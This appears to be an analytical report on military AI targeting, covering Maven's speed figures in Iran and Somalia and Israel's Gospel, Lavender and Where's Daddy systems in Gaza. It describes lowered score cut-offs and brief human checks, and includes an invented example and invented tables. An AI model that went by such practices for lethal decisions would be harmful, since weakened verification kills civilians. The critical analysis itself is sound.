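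A 10 per cent chance of catching an error is probably too high. Someone typing a grid reference into the fifth system often had little other information, so he couldn't have seen that the supposed launcher was a trailer. If the chance is 2 per cent at each transfer, seven transfers catch only 13 per cent of the wrong targets, and the merged system does better until about a third of the incoming targets are wrong. Maven also lets anyone with the right access easily open the original video, which makes a serious check easier than it used to be.

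The merging itself seems defensible, but the danger is that a force removes the accidental checks without replacing them. It could deliberately restore a second reader. Maven already shows users different data depending on their role and clearance, so a unit could in principle have a column that only a second analyst may clear, after opening the video. One person with time to look would probably catch more mistakes than seven people busy typing. But this check would take minutes, and the Pentagon wanted Maven in large part to save minutes. Training will also matter, and the U.S. Army is preparing an eight-hour course for Maven operators, which may be enough time to learn the program but is hardly enough to learn to read imagery.

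### Records, damage and other people's data

Maven can create a target record in three clicks, but the video may not show all the information the record needs. An analyst looking at a building from above can't necessarily tell who uses it now or when anyone last checked. Much of that information comes from intelligence agencies. GAO reports that the agencies' own leaders have described their data as generally not accessible, and that the agencies and the military follow different data standards. People still have to obtain the information and keep it current. According to press reports, on the first day of the Iran war American forces hit a school in a building that had previously been part of a military complex.

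Damage assessment also remains mostly human work. Maven gives analysts a place to watch the strike and file their conclusions, which the Seventh Air Force did not have. But if the only available camera shows smoke, analysts still have to guess at the damage.

The most persistent weakness is data sharing between organisations. GAO's audit examined Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons across all the services. Feinberg's memo has since placed Maven at the centre of that plan. GAO found that the services and regional commands were building their own systems largely in isolation, with no framework for deciding which ones to fund or for measuring progress. The plan's early slogan was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now mostly regard this idea as unrealistic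 and unhelpful.

Secrecy rules cause some of the longest delays. Once someone has marked a record as closed to foreigners, the marking can be difficult to change, even if sharing the record would help the United States. Officials told GAO that if Australia and Japan each share data with the United States but not with each other, the two can't join the same data-sharing network. Better software can show a record to everyone who has permission to see it, but officials still have to grant that permission.

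Other obstacles are commercial. Contractors' proprietary connections make it harder to link systems. Officials from several organisations also told GAO that they feared becoming dependent on a single contractor's AI software, which the audit doesn't name. The Pentagon has since made a long-term commitment to Palantir's platform despite that concern.

GAO published its findings in April 2025, and some of what it described has since changed. Maven is now in every regional command. Until October 2026, the Marines' licence covered only certain units on one secret network. The new licence covers the whole service on any network a user may access. This lets many more people use the same program, but it doesn't settle how the services should divide the work or the money. In July 2026, GAO still listed all three of its recommendations as open, including the one calling for a framework.

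Supply data is another gap. In September 2026 Stanley said that the Pentagon was very good at using data tactically but not at connecting its supply records back to the manufacturers. The Iran war had shown that commanders needed a better way to plan against a 90-day picture of their munitions. Maven can show an analyst which aircraft would reach a vehicle soonest, but a commander also needs to know whether the aircraft's missile will be harder to spare in three months.

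## Targets per hour and the argument for speed

Maven's reputation for speed is based on a few numbers, such as 1,000 decisions an hour or 1,000 targets struck in a day. Officials and journalists often quote them together, although they measure different things.

*Latency* is the time one target takes from detection to strike. *Throughput* is the number of targets a process handles in a given time. *Accuracy*, as used here, is the share of the resulting decisions that are right. Suppose a targeting cell takes an hour per target but works on 30 at once, so it finishes 30 an hour. Adding a second identical cell would double the throughput, but a launcher that drives off 40 minutes after detection would still escape. If the first cell instead cut its time to ten minutes but could handle only one target at once, it could strike the launcher in time but would finish only six targets an hour. Neither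 change would make the decision to identify an object as a launcher more likely to be right.

Targeting figures also depend on which stage of the kill chain they count, because systems detect far more objects than forces strike. By November 2025 the vision models of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) had produced billions of detections, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that summarised an excerpt from Katrina Manson's book. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war.

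| Figure | What it counts | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour | Decisions, including decisions not to attack | A goal |
| 20 people instead of 2,000 | Staff of a targeting cell | Reported from exercises |
| 80 an hour instead of 30 | One officer's approvals | His own estimate |
| 5,000 a day | Targets "processed" | Officials' claim |
| 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck | Official count from the Iran war |

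### The numbers from Scarlet Dragon

The first two figures come from the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System* dates the first exercise to late 2020. General Michael Kurilla, then the corps commander, wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps". Other services and regional commands connected their own software and hardware to an exercise in October 2021, and NATO members joined one in 2023. Probasco reports that Kurilla judged progress by how efficient the targeting was, not by whether developers had met platform milestones. This was a good way to avoid paying for software that nobody would use, but it may also explain why the public results cover speed and staffing and include nothing comparable on mistakes.

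According to Probasco's 2024 study, Army leaders hoped firing units would make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, by which they meant "choosing and dismissing targets". If 950 of those decisions were dismissals of tractors and grain trailers, only 50 would lead to an attack. The Army Times headline *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* refers to targets rather than decisions, though the article itself has "1,000 tactical decisions".

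Two years later, Vision of Humanity (2026), a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, wrote that Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command had "seemingly confirmed" that the military had reached the benchmark. But Cooper had said that AI tools could cut processes from hours or days to seconds, which is a claim about latency, not about how many decisions anyone makes in an hour. Nobody has published evidence that a unit has reached 1,000.

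The comparison of 20 people with the 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war cell, which handled urgent targets, is a claim about labour. Probasco deliberately leaves out operational details, and the comparison doesn't include an hourly rate or an error rate for either cell. It also compares an exercise with a war, and the figure of 20 excludes the contractors and agency staff who build and maintain the software. The labour saving is probably large even if it is much smaller than a hundredfold.

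The exercises also produced a latency figure, with C4ISRNET reporting that a "target pass" now takes under one minute. This seems to be the time needed to hand a target over, which could still follow an hour of searching and precede an hour's flight.

In Manson's 2024 reporting for Bloomberg, a targeting officer estimated that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. If he were wrong about 5 per cent of targets at either speed, his mistaken approvals would rise from 1.5 an hour to 4. But on a fixed list of 240 targets he would make 12 mistakes either way, in three hours instead of eight. Faster approval does more harm if it makes him less careful, or if his superiors use the five hours he saved to give him a longer list.

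### From 5,000 processed to 1,000 struck

Some accounts say Maven can handle 5,000 targets an hour, others 5,000 a day. The daily figure is better sourced. Hvylya attributes it to NGA officials in Manson's book, who described a rise from under 100 targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision, and to 5,000 once language models were added to Maven. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on an interview with Manson, reports the same increase from 1,000 to 5,000 a day. These increases also match the tenfold and fivefold gains that CSIS cites from the book.

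It is less clear what the officials were counting. Hvylya writes of "hitting" targets, while GZERO Media says the system could "process" them. "Process" must be closer, because American forces carried out far fewer than 5,000 strikes a day in Iran.

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours of Epic Fury, the operation in Iran that began on February 28, 2026 (U.S. Army, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*). The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported slightly lower running totals from Central Command: 900 after one day, 1,200 after two and 1,700 after three. The second day added 300 targets and the third 500, which is probably where the often-quoted "300 to 500 a day" comes from.

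The range holds up for the first month. U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives a total of about 6,000 targets, which works out to some 430 a day from day 4 to day 13. Its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) gives more than 11,000, or about 310 a day from day 14 to day 29. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites a White House total of more than 13,000 after 38 days, which implies about 220 a day from day 30 to day 38. These averages are rough because the later totals are rounded.

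CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That is hard to reconcile with Cooper's comparison in Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), where he describes the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If "scale" means targets struck, the military could already hit several hundred in a day long before Maven existed. The tenfold gain may apply to finding and preparing new targets rather than striking them.

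The first day is a poor test of that job. Caine said that planners had prepared hundreds of the targets beforehand, and the size of an opening salvo depends heavily on how many aircraft and missiles are in range. Manson herself told Tech Policy Press that the thousand targets don't "have to be because of AI". The hundreds of targets a day that followed are a better test, because a force has to keep adding targets as it works through its prepared list.

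### Why officers want speed

Supporters of faster kill chains have a serious argument. Enemy weapons move, so a slow attack may arrive after they have left. The side that strikes first can destroy the other's launchers before they fire. Sensors now collect far more data than people can examine, so processing delays the strike, and software can speed it up without making anyone less careful. Brigadier General John Cogbill of Central Command, as quoted by Hvylya, said that "shortening kill chains is universally good."

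Some targets move, and commanders wanted to strike them quickly long before Maven. In 2000 General John Jumper, who led the Air Force's combat command, wanted to destroy newly found targets within "single-digit minutes". Many other targets are fixed. The 13,000 targets in Iran included 1,450 that the White House classed as part of the industrial base. Planners can usually spend another day checking a factory without losing the chance to strike it. Even when they want to hit a hundred fixed sites at once, before the enemy can react, they can check those sites beforehand.

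Acting first matters most when each side is hunting the other's weapons, because an artillery battery that is slower to fire may be destroyed before it can. Klare reports that American officials valued Maven's speed in Iran because it let them keep hitting Iranian forces before they could recover. Commanders could feed in damage reports and get a new target list within minutes. But the new list would repeat any error in those reports, and the truck counts from Laos show how large such errors can be.

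Speed is much less of an advantage against an enemy who can barely shoot back. In Somalia this year, American forces have struck about once every two or three days, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, an Arabic summary of reporting by the Guardian. A wanted man may drive away during an extra hour of checking, but the delay seldom exposes American forces to a counterattack. So "universally good" is too strong. The harm from an hour's delay differs from war to war, and sometimes the delay lets an analyst see that the man has his children in the car.

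Whether software adds speed without loss of care depends on what a force does with the time it saves. Suppose an analyst spends 58 minutes collecting data on a target and 2 minutes judging it, close to the 97-to-3 split that Cukor remembered, and Maven cuts the collecting to 8 minutes. She could now spend 52 minutes judging each target, far more carefully than before. Or she could handle six targets an hour and still judge each for 2 minutes. CSIS would then be right that no target gets less care than before, but none gets more, and she approves six times as many after the same brief review. If her commander asks for ten an hour, she has only 6 minutes per target, which is less than the collecting takes and leaves no time for judging.

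Manson thinks practice is moving in the last direction. According to GZERO Media, she believes the process runs so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is "quietly eroding". Her judgment is based on interviews, not measurements, but defenders of Maven haven't published measurements of care either. They argue more convincingly that being slow didn't make the old process careful.

### When processing is no longer the limit

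Processing was a bottleneck at the detection stage, and no army could solve it by hiring more analysts. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

Other limits on speed apply later in the chain. In July 2026 CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Probasco's study, examined how similar software could help with ammunition resupply and air mission planning. It found that the main obstacle in both was getting the data, not building the software. Much of the data is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. The military still plans each day's flights on a decades-old 72-hour cycle, which CSET thinks AI tools could allow it to revisit. Until that cycle changes, a target that Maven handles in a minute may wait days for an aircraft unless commanders divert one.

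The Iran campaign is the best available evidence on this point. If Maven could process 5,000 targets a day, and forces struck between 220 and 500 on most days, then processing didn't limit the number of strikes. Perhaps forces ran short of aircraft, weapons they were willing to use, or targets worth striking. The 5,000 may also have been mostly detections nobody would want to bomb. Central Command counted more than 11,000 combat flights in the first 29 days, about one for each target struck. That match is partly a coincidence, because ships and ground launchers hit some of the targets, but 5,000 strikes a day would have required many more flights or many more weapons per flight.

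The supply of munitions is a harder limit. Striking 5,000 targets a day for 38 days would take 190,000 weapons at one weapon per target. The United States has plenty of cheap guided bombs, but its long-range cruise missiles number in the thousands and take a long time to replace. A faster targeting process could make the shortage worse by giving commanders more targets that seem worth a missile. When missiles are scarce, the process would be most useful for ranking targets well, which depends more on accuracy and judgment than on how many targets it can process.

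Central Command said it was attacking Iran to "dismantle the Iranian regime's security apparatus". But the total of 13,000 targets struck is not a count of targets destroyed, and a regime might survive the loss of most of its buildings. Somalia is a clearer case because the campaign there has gone on for so long. American forces have carried out 190 strikes since Donald Trump returned to office, but al-Shabaab, the Islamist group they are fighting, still holds large areas and last year came within 40 kilometres of the capital. Al Jazeera reports that some analysts call this a "strategic stalemate". More strikes have not won the war, though they may have prevented something worse.

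### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia is also where researchers have come closest to a before-and-after test of Maven's effect on civilians. In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published *Maven's dawn*, a study by the journalist Namir Shabibi (2026). He compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before and the two years after December 2017. He chose that date based on Manson's reporting that Maven's vision models reached Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces, that month. Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), gives the results.

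Strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about 1 in 7 to more than 1 in 5.

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. Before Maven there were 0.39 civilian deaths per strike. At that rate, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The remaining 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. That rise may be real, but few strikes harmed civilians in either period, about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of the 153 later ones (one in five). If the underlying risk were unchanged, chance would produce a gap at least that wide roughly one time in four.

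A larger difficulty is that American policy changed at almost the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Earlier rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened them and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the risk in each one, even without new software. In The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, an analyst who worked on the strikes in 2018 said there was "almost no quality control on the vetting".

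Figures from later years suggest that policy has the stronger influence on the number of strikes. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 strikes in Somalia in Trump's first term, 51 in Joe Biden's four years and at least 190 so far in Trump's second term. Strikes fell by three quarters under Biden even though Maven kept growing.

Shabibi acknowledges these other causes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so he could not separate the strikes that began with a Maven detection from the rest. He mainly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and the data support that. They don't show that Maven increased harm, or rule out that the toll would have been even higher without Maven.

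Palantir maintains that its technology helps protect civilians. This is plausible, because a commander who sees more of a site is more likely to notice a family living there, and one who knows a target's exact position can use a smaller bomb. A human rights group cited by Vision of Humanity counted more than 1,700 civilian deaths in the first weeks of the Iran war. That total doesn't show whether the technology protected civilians, because Israel was also bombing Iran and nobody knows how many civilians would have died in the same campaign without Maven.

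One case in Shabibi's study shows how better detection can harm civilians. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim.

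If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the failure came in deciding who was in it. Worse software might have missed the vehicle, and the three men might have got home. Information spares civilians when it shows who is at a site and reaches someone with the time and authority to call off the attack. A program that only finds more vehicles gives the commander more targets. The Pentagon could check which effect has been larger by comparing strikes that began with a Maven detection to other strikes approved in the same months under the same rules.

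## Machine-generated targets in Gaza

In the raid on al-Baghdadi, software found a vehicle and people decided who was in it. The Israeli army has reportedly used software for part of the identification too. In *target generation*, software proposes whom or what to attack, whereas in object recognition it finds something that someone is already looking for. An analyst searching for launchers knows what a launcher is and that her forces may attack one, so she only has to find it. In Gaza, according to Israeli intelligence officers, software searched records on most of the population for people who resembled known militants, and for buildings connected with them.

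Mistakes are harder to see when software labels people as members of Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, than when it labels equipment. If a vision model labels a grain trailer as a launcher, an analyst can see the mistake in the video. Membership in Hamas isn't visible in a picture, so the software infers it from records such as a man's contacts and movements, and anyone checking the inference has to study those records too.

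### The target bank

An army's *target bank* is its store of targets with files ready for a strike. Israel used to fill its bank slowly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that officers had sometimes created 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas an AI-based system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. His remarks appear in *'A mass assassination factory'*, a November 2023 investigation by the left-leaning Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication, Local Call. Some of the investigation's seven current and former intelligence sources recalled that the air force had run out of worthwhile targets in both 2014 and 2021, when it was striking 100 to 200 a day.

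The next war began on October 7, 2023, after Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took some 250 hostages. The army says it attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza in the first 35 days, about 430 a day. A system adding 100 a day would have supplied only 3,500 of them. The rest must have come from older files, faster generation or looser rules about what counted as a target. *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, a summary by the Israeli news site Ynet of a December 2024 New York Times investigation, reports that the army used up its pre-war target bank within days and then relied heavily on AI.

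The rules about which buildings could be attacked clearly affected the number of targets. Of the 2,687 targets in the first five days, 1,329 were what the army calls "power targets", such as residential towers, banks and government offices. An air force general said each attack had a legitimate military target. +972 Magazine's sources said the purpose of these attacks was to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas, and one recalled instructions to look for towers where half a floor could be linked to the group. People following that instruction could find many towers even without software.

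The army also widened its definition of a "human target", according to +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), a second investigation with Local Call that drew on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. Previously, the term had covered only senior commanders, whom the army could kill at home with civilians around them. Officers had to establish each man's rank, find his house and know when he was in it, which was feasible for a few dozen people. After October 7 the army extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. It had not kept track of the junior members and now had to identify tens of thousands of people, so it turned to software.

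### Three tools

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The military has publicly described it as a way to produce targets quickly with automatic tools. According to Ynet's summary, it cross-references phone calls, satellite images and phone locations. +972 Magazine's sources said the system's recommendations included the homes of suspected militants.

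+972 Magazine's sources said that *Lavender* gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses *positive-unlabelled learning*. Developers give the program the records of people the army believes to be militants, along with the unlabelled records of everyone else. The program looks for features that are common in the first group and rarer in the second, then scores each person by those features. Because the second group contains both civilians and undiscovered militants, with no labels to distinguish them, the score measures how much someone resembles the people the army already suspects.

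A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who headed Unit 8200, a signals intelligence unit, gives examples of features useful for identifying militants. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. People whose homes have been destroyed in a war also change phones and addresses often.

*Where's Daddy* follows the phones of listed people and alerts an officer when one of them reaches a particular place, often the family home. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said the army preferred to attack suspected militants at home because they were easier to find there. Surveillance records could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a house.

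### One person, from score to strike

Sami is a fictional dispatcher for Gaza's civil defence rescue service who has never belonged to an armed group. The steps below follow the sources' account of the war's early weeks, but the scores are made up.

1. *People:* Data scientists choose the records from which Lavender learns. Some are of civil defence workers.
2. *Software:* Lavender gives Sami a 74. He shares a WhatsApp group with a militant from his street and has moved twice since the bombing began.
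3. *People:* Officers set the cut-off at 70.
4. *Software:* Sami goes on the list, with everyone else who scored 70 or more.
5. *People:* An intelligence officer listens to a call from his phone, hears a man's voice and passes him. This takes 20 seconds.
6. *People:* Another officer copies his name, along with several hundred others, into Where's Daddy.
7. *Software:* At eleven at night his phone reaches his family's house, and a targeting officer gets an alert.
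8. *People:* The targeting officer marks the house. Staff compare the expected civilian deaths with a limit fixed in advance and choose an unguided bomb, because Sami is supposedly junior and the building is small.
9. *People:* A pilot drops the bomb.

People act at six of the nine steps, but none of them checks whether Sami is a militant. The officer who listens to the call comes closest, and she checks only whether he is male. The reasoning was that the armed groups have no women, so a woman's voice meant the machine had probably made a mistake.

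That check would detect that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his brother. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of this second kind, in which an operative had passed his phone to a son, a brother or another man. The magazine's sources also said that some strikes hit houses when the target was not there, because nobody had verified his location at the time.

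The hand-off into Where's Daddy did not slow the kill chain or give anyone a chance to notice an error, although hand-offs between people can do both. One source said that he had added about 1,200 names to the system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level to have made.

### Moving the cut-off

If the officers had chosen a cut-off of 80 that day, Sami would not have been on the list. The table shows the possible effects of different cut-offs in an invented town with 500 actual militants.

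| Cut-off | People on the list | Militants | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| 80 | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| 70 | 600 | 300 | 300 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 finds another 120 militants, which is why a commander might want to do it. It also adds 280 other people, many of whom, like Sami, share a few habits with militants for ordinary reasons.

B. told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold, and that superiors shouted at them to produce more targets. If he is right, the evidence needed to put a man on the list depended partly on how many targets the army wanted that day.

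The timing of checks also matters, because a sample measures the accuracy only of the list it was drawn from. According to the sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the lists, about two weeks into the war. Taken at face value, the result means that about one in ten people on that list were not affiliated with Hamas. In the invented town, a sample taken at a cut-off of 80 would be 90 per cent correct. If officers then lowered the cut-off to 70 and still relied on that figure, they would be using a list that was half wrong.

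There is some reason to think this happened. B said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. If 90 per cent were militants, that would be 33,300, but Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, or the estimate could be low. It is also quite possible that the longest list was less accurate than the sample.

Officers could also lengthen the list without changing the cut-off, by widening the definition of a Hamas operative. B. recalled periods when they did so and Lavender began to select police and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. This also weakens the sample check, because a policeman who worked for the Hamas government could count as "affiliated with Hamas", and so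 as a correct result, without being a fighter.

B. nevertheless defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, because "the machine did it coldly." This is a fair point about individual judgments, since an angry officer might see guilt in every file. But people in the same state of mind were setting the cut-off and the definition, which applied to everyone on the list. Another source argued that verifying a junior militant was not worth an officer's time and that the army had to live with some mistakes, but this assumes that the man is a junior militant, which the verification would have established.

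### How each claim is known

Some of these claims come from the military itself, while others depend on a single officer's memory.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The army uses the Gospel to produce targets quickly | A military statement of November 2, 2023 |
| Israeli intelligence has scored people by their likeness to known militants | A Unit 8200 officer's lecture in 2023 |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four of the six sources; the military denies that such a kill list existed |
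| The only check on junior targets was whether they were men | Unnamed sources, including B. |
| The check took about 20 seconds | B., describing his own work |
| About 90 per cent of a sample was correct | Sources' accounts of an internal check |
| Software alerts officers when a listed person reaches a location | Unnamed sources; Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function |

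The sources are anonymous, but they described work they had done themselves, and several admitted to things that reflect badly on them. Their accounts don't entirely agree. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions in case a war with Hezbollah began in Lebanon. But others said the approval to rely on Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war, and one said the army put everyone Lavender had marked into the tracking systems a few weeks after the start. The officers may have worked in different rooms or remembered different weeks. The 37,000 figure is the number of people marked, not the number of houses bombed. By November 10 the army had attacked 15,000 targets of all kinds.

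United Nations figures cited by +972 Magazine independently support the claim that many people died at home. More than half of those killed in the first month, 6,120 people, came from 1,340 families. The figures don't show how the army chose those homes. Any of the strikes could have resulted from the Gospel, Lavender or an ordinary intelligence file.

Press coverage can make the evidence look broader than it is. UPI (2024) attributes the figure of 37,000 to a Guardian report, but Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the +972 and Guardian reports are not independent. An analyst at RUSI, a British defence think tank, writes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the military opens its systems to them. He still thinks the evidence suggests that the army is aiming for speed rather than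 accuracy.

### The military's reply

In a reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It said the "system" was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, so that analysts had current information on members of armed groups, and not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. The IDF also said that information systems were only tools, and that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions.

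According to the reply, members of organised armed groups and people who take a direct part in hostilities are lawful targets, and Israel's legal policy on this had not changed during the war. IDF procedures called for an assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target. The reply also stated that the IDF did not make these assessments by category or carry out strikes when the expected harm was excessive. The IDF used several methods to estimate that harm, and commanders had to judge proportionality on what they knew before the strike, not on its results.

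The IDF also said that it chose munitions according to the target and its surroundings, including nearby civilians and critical infrastructure. It said that unguided bombs were standard in developed militaries, that Israeli aircraft calculated precise release points for them, and that most of the munitions it used were guided. It accused Hamas of placing fighters and weapons among civilians, in hospitals, schools and homes, and of using the population as a shield. The IDF said that it investigated exceptional incidents, and it rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

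### Where the accounts conflict

Much of this is compatible with what the officers described. Officers can spend 20 seconds listening for a man's voice even when directives require an independent examination. A database that is not meant to be a target list can become one if officers bomb the people in it. The officers agreed that Hamas operates among civilians, but said the army often struck men in homes where no military activity was taking place.

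The army's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is much harder to accept, because the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" in a February 2023 lecture. The army had first used the tool in Gaza in 2021. In footage obtained by +972 Magazine, he says, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also stressed that people make the final decisions. The army may have stopped using the tool by the time of its reply, or it may not regard ranking people by likeness as prediction.

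That tool may not have been Lavender. Ynet's summary of the New York Times investigation describes Lavender as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which is closer to the military's description. A separate program may have done the scoring and supplied the names, in which case Sami would still have ended up on a list.

The accounts also conflict over whether analysts examined every target. The military's reply to the Guardian described only what the directives call for, but its statement to +972 said that "each target is examined individually". The officers said that the army had stopped requiring this for junior targets, which contradicts the statement to +972 if both describe the same weeks.

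The New York Times investigation gives more support to the officers on this point. According to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, the newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped select and vet targets. It found that after October 7 mid-ranking officers could approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, and that the army began targeting rank-and-file militants at home. Six officers told the paper that the databases sometimes held outdated information, so the army could mistake a civilian for a militant. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its methods had remained lawful. Neither Reuters nor Ynet mentions the 20-second check or the 90 per cent sample, and the evidence for both still comes from +972 Magazine's sources.

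Human Rights Watch also corroborates the officers' account of what the tools do, though it could not document when or where the military had used them. It objects that a high score creates a presumption that a person is a target, which reverses the presumption of civilian status in the laws of war. This objection would apply even if analysts did review every name. The IDF is right that members of an armed group are lawful targets, but that does not settle what evidence of membership is sufficient, and resemblance to other members is weak evidence.

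### Newer tools

The Week's *Ethical concerns dominate Israel's expansive use of AI in Gaza* (2025) summarises a second New York Times investigation, which found that many of the Israeli military's AI projects came from Unit 8200 working with reservists employed at companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta. The reservists set up a group called "The Studio" to build them. Calling up such people lets an army produce new tools during a war, when it has little time to test them. American officials asked the Israeli military to explain its reasons for AI-guided strikes that risked heavy civilian casualties.

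In *AP exposes Big Tech AI systems' direct role in warfare*, Associated Press reporters Biesecker, Mednick and Burke (2025) investigated Israel's use of American companies' AI models. In AI Now Institute's *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, calls their report the first confirmation that militaries use commercial models directly in war. If such a model mistranslated a phone call, the error could raise a man's score, and an officer who listened only for a male voice would not notice the mistranslation.

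The record in Gaza is a poor guide to how well such tools would work in Israel's wars in Lebanon and Iran. Israel controlled Gaza's communications networks and had collected information on most of its 2.3 million residents, so it could train the software on phone records and use it to track people's phones to their homes. It has no comparable control over networks in Lebanon or Iran. A program that scored people there would have to be trained on different and probably less complete records, so even if the 90 per cent accuracy figure for Gaza were reliable, it would not apply.

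## How errors and base rates behave when stages are linked

A figure such as Lavender's 90 per cent describes one stage of the kill chain. The number of wrong strikes also depends on how later stages handle mistakes. Stages can be linked as a *filter*, where each can reject what the previous one passed, or as a *hand-on*, where each assumes the previous result is right and builds on it.

In a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, the 18th Airborne Corps had soldiers check a program's choice of target before the system contacted a weapon. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reports that the program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and asked soldiers to confirm the choice. The system sent a message to a rocket launcher only after they agreed. The soldiers could have rejected the target if the program had picked a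 bus.

Katrina Manson gave Tech Policy Press an example of one stage passing an error to the next, from Afghanistan in 2001, long before Maven. American forces were calling in a strike when their device ran out of battery. When it came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the strike hit the Americans.

A stage that filters out errors can start passing them on without any change to the software. An Israeli officer, B., quoted by Common Dreams, said that he and his colleagues at first checked whether the machine had made a mistake, but later checked only that the target was a man. An officer still checked targets before a strike, but could catch only the mistake of targeting someone who was not a man.

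Maven has also reduced the number of points where people could filter out errors. Manson found in 2023 and 2024 that Maven's developers counted six points in their decision loop where a person took part. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of them, and a person was becoming a supervisor at one. The count doesn't measure how much checking happened at each point.

### Multiplying the errors

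In a chain of three stages, one program might identify a vehicle, another translate a message about it, and a third work out its position. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. With five such stages, it is about 59 per cent.

This multiplication assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that a failure at one stage doesn't change the chance of failure at another. The share of cases the chain gets right must lie between 70 per cent, if the three programs always fail on different cases, and 90 per cent, if they all fail on the same ones. The 27 per cent is the share of cases with at least one mistake, and not every mistake causes a wrong strike. A clumsy translation, for example, may still convey the right meaning.

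When stages act as filters, the same multiplication applies separately to real targets and to everything else. Suppose each of three independent filters passes 90 per cent of launchers and 10 per cent of harmless vehicles. About 73 per cent of the launchers and 1 in 1,000 of the harmless vehicles will get through all three. Filters can therefore remove nearly all the false targets, but here they also lose more than a quarter of the real ones. A commander who is short of targets will notice that loss and may be tempted to drop a filter.

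### When the real targets are rare

How many false targets a filter leaves depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of a population that belongs to the class being searched for. People tend to overlook the base rate when they hear that a test is highly accurate. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), a paper on finding structural damage in images, calls this mistake the base rate fallacy and says it is especially common when people evaluate machine-learning models meant to detect very rare events.

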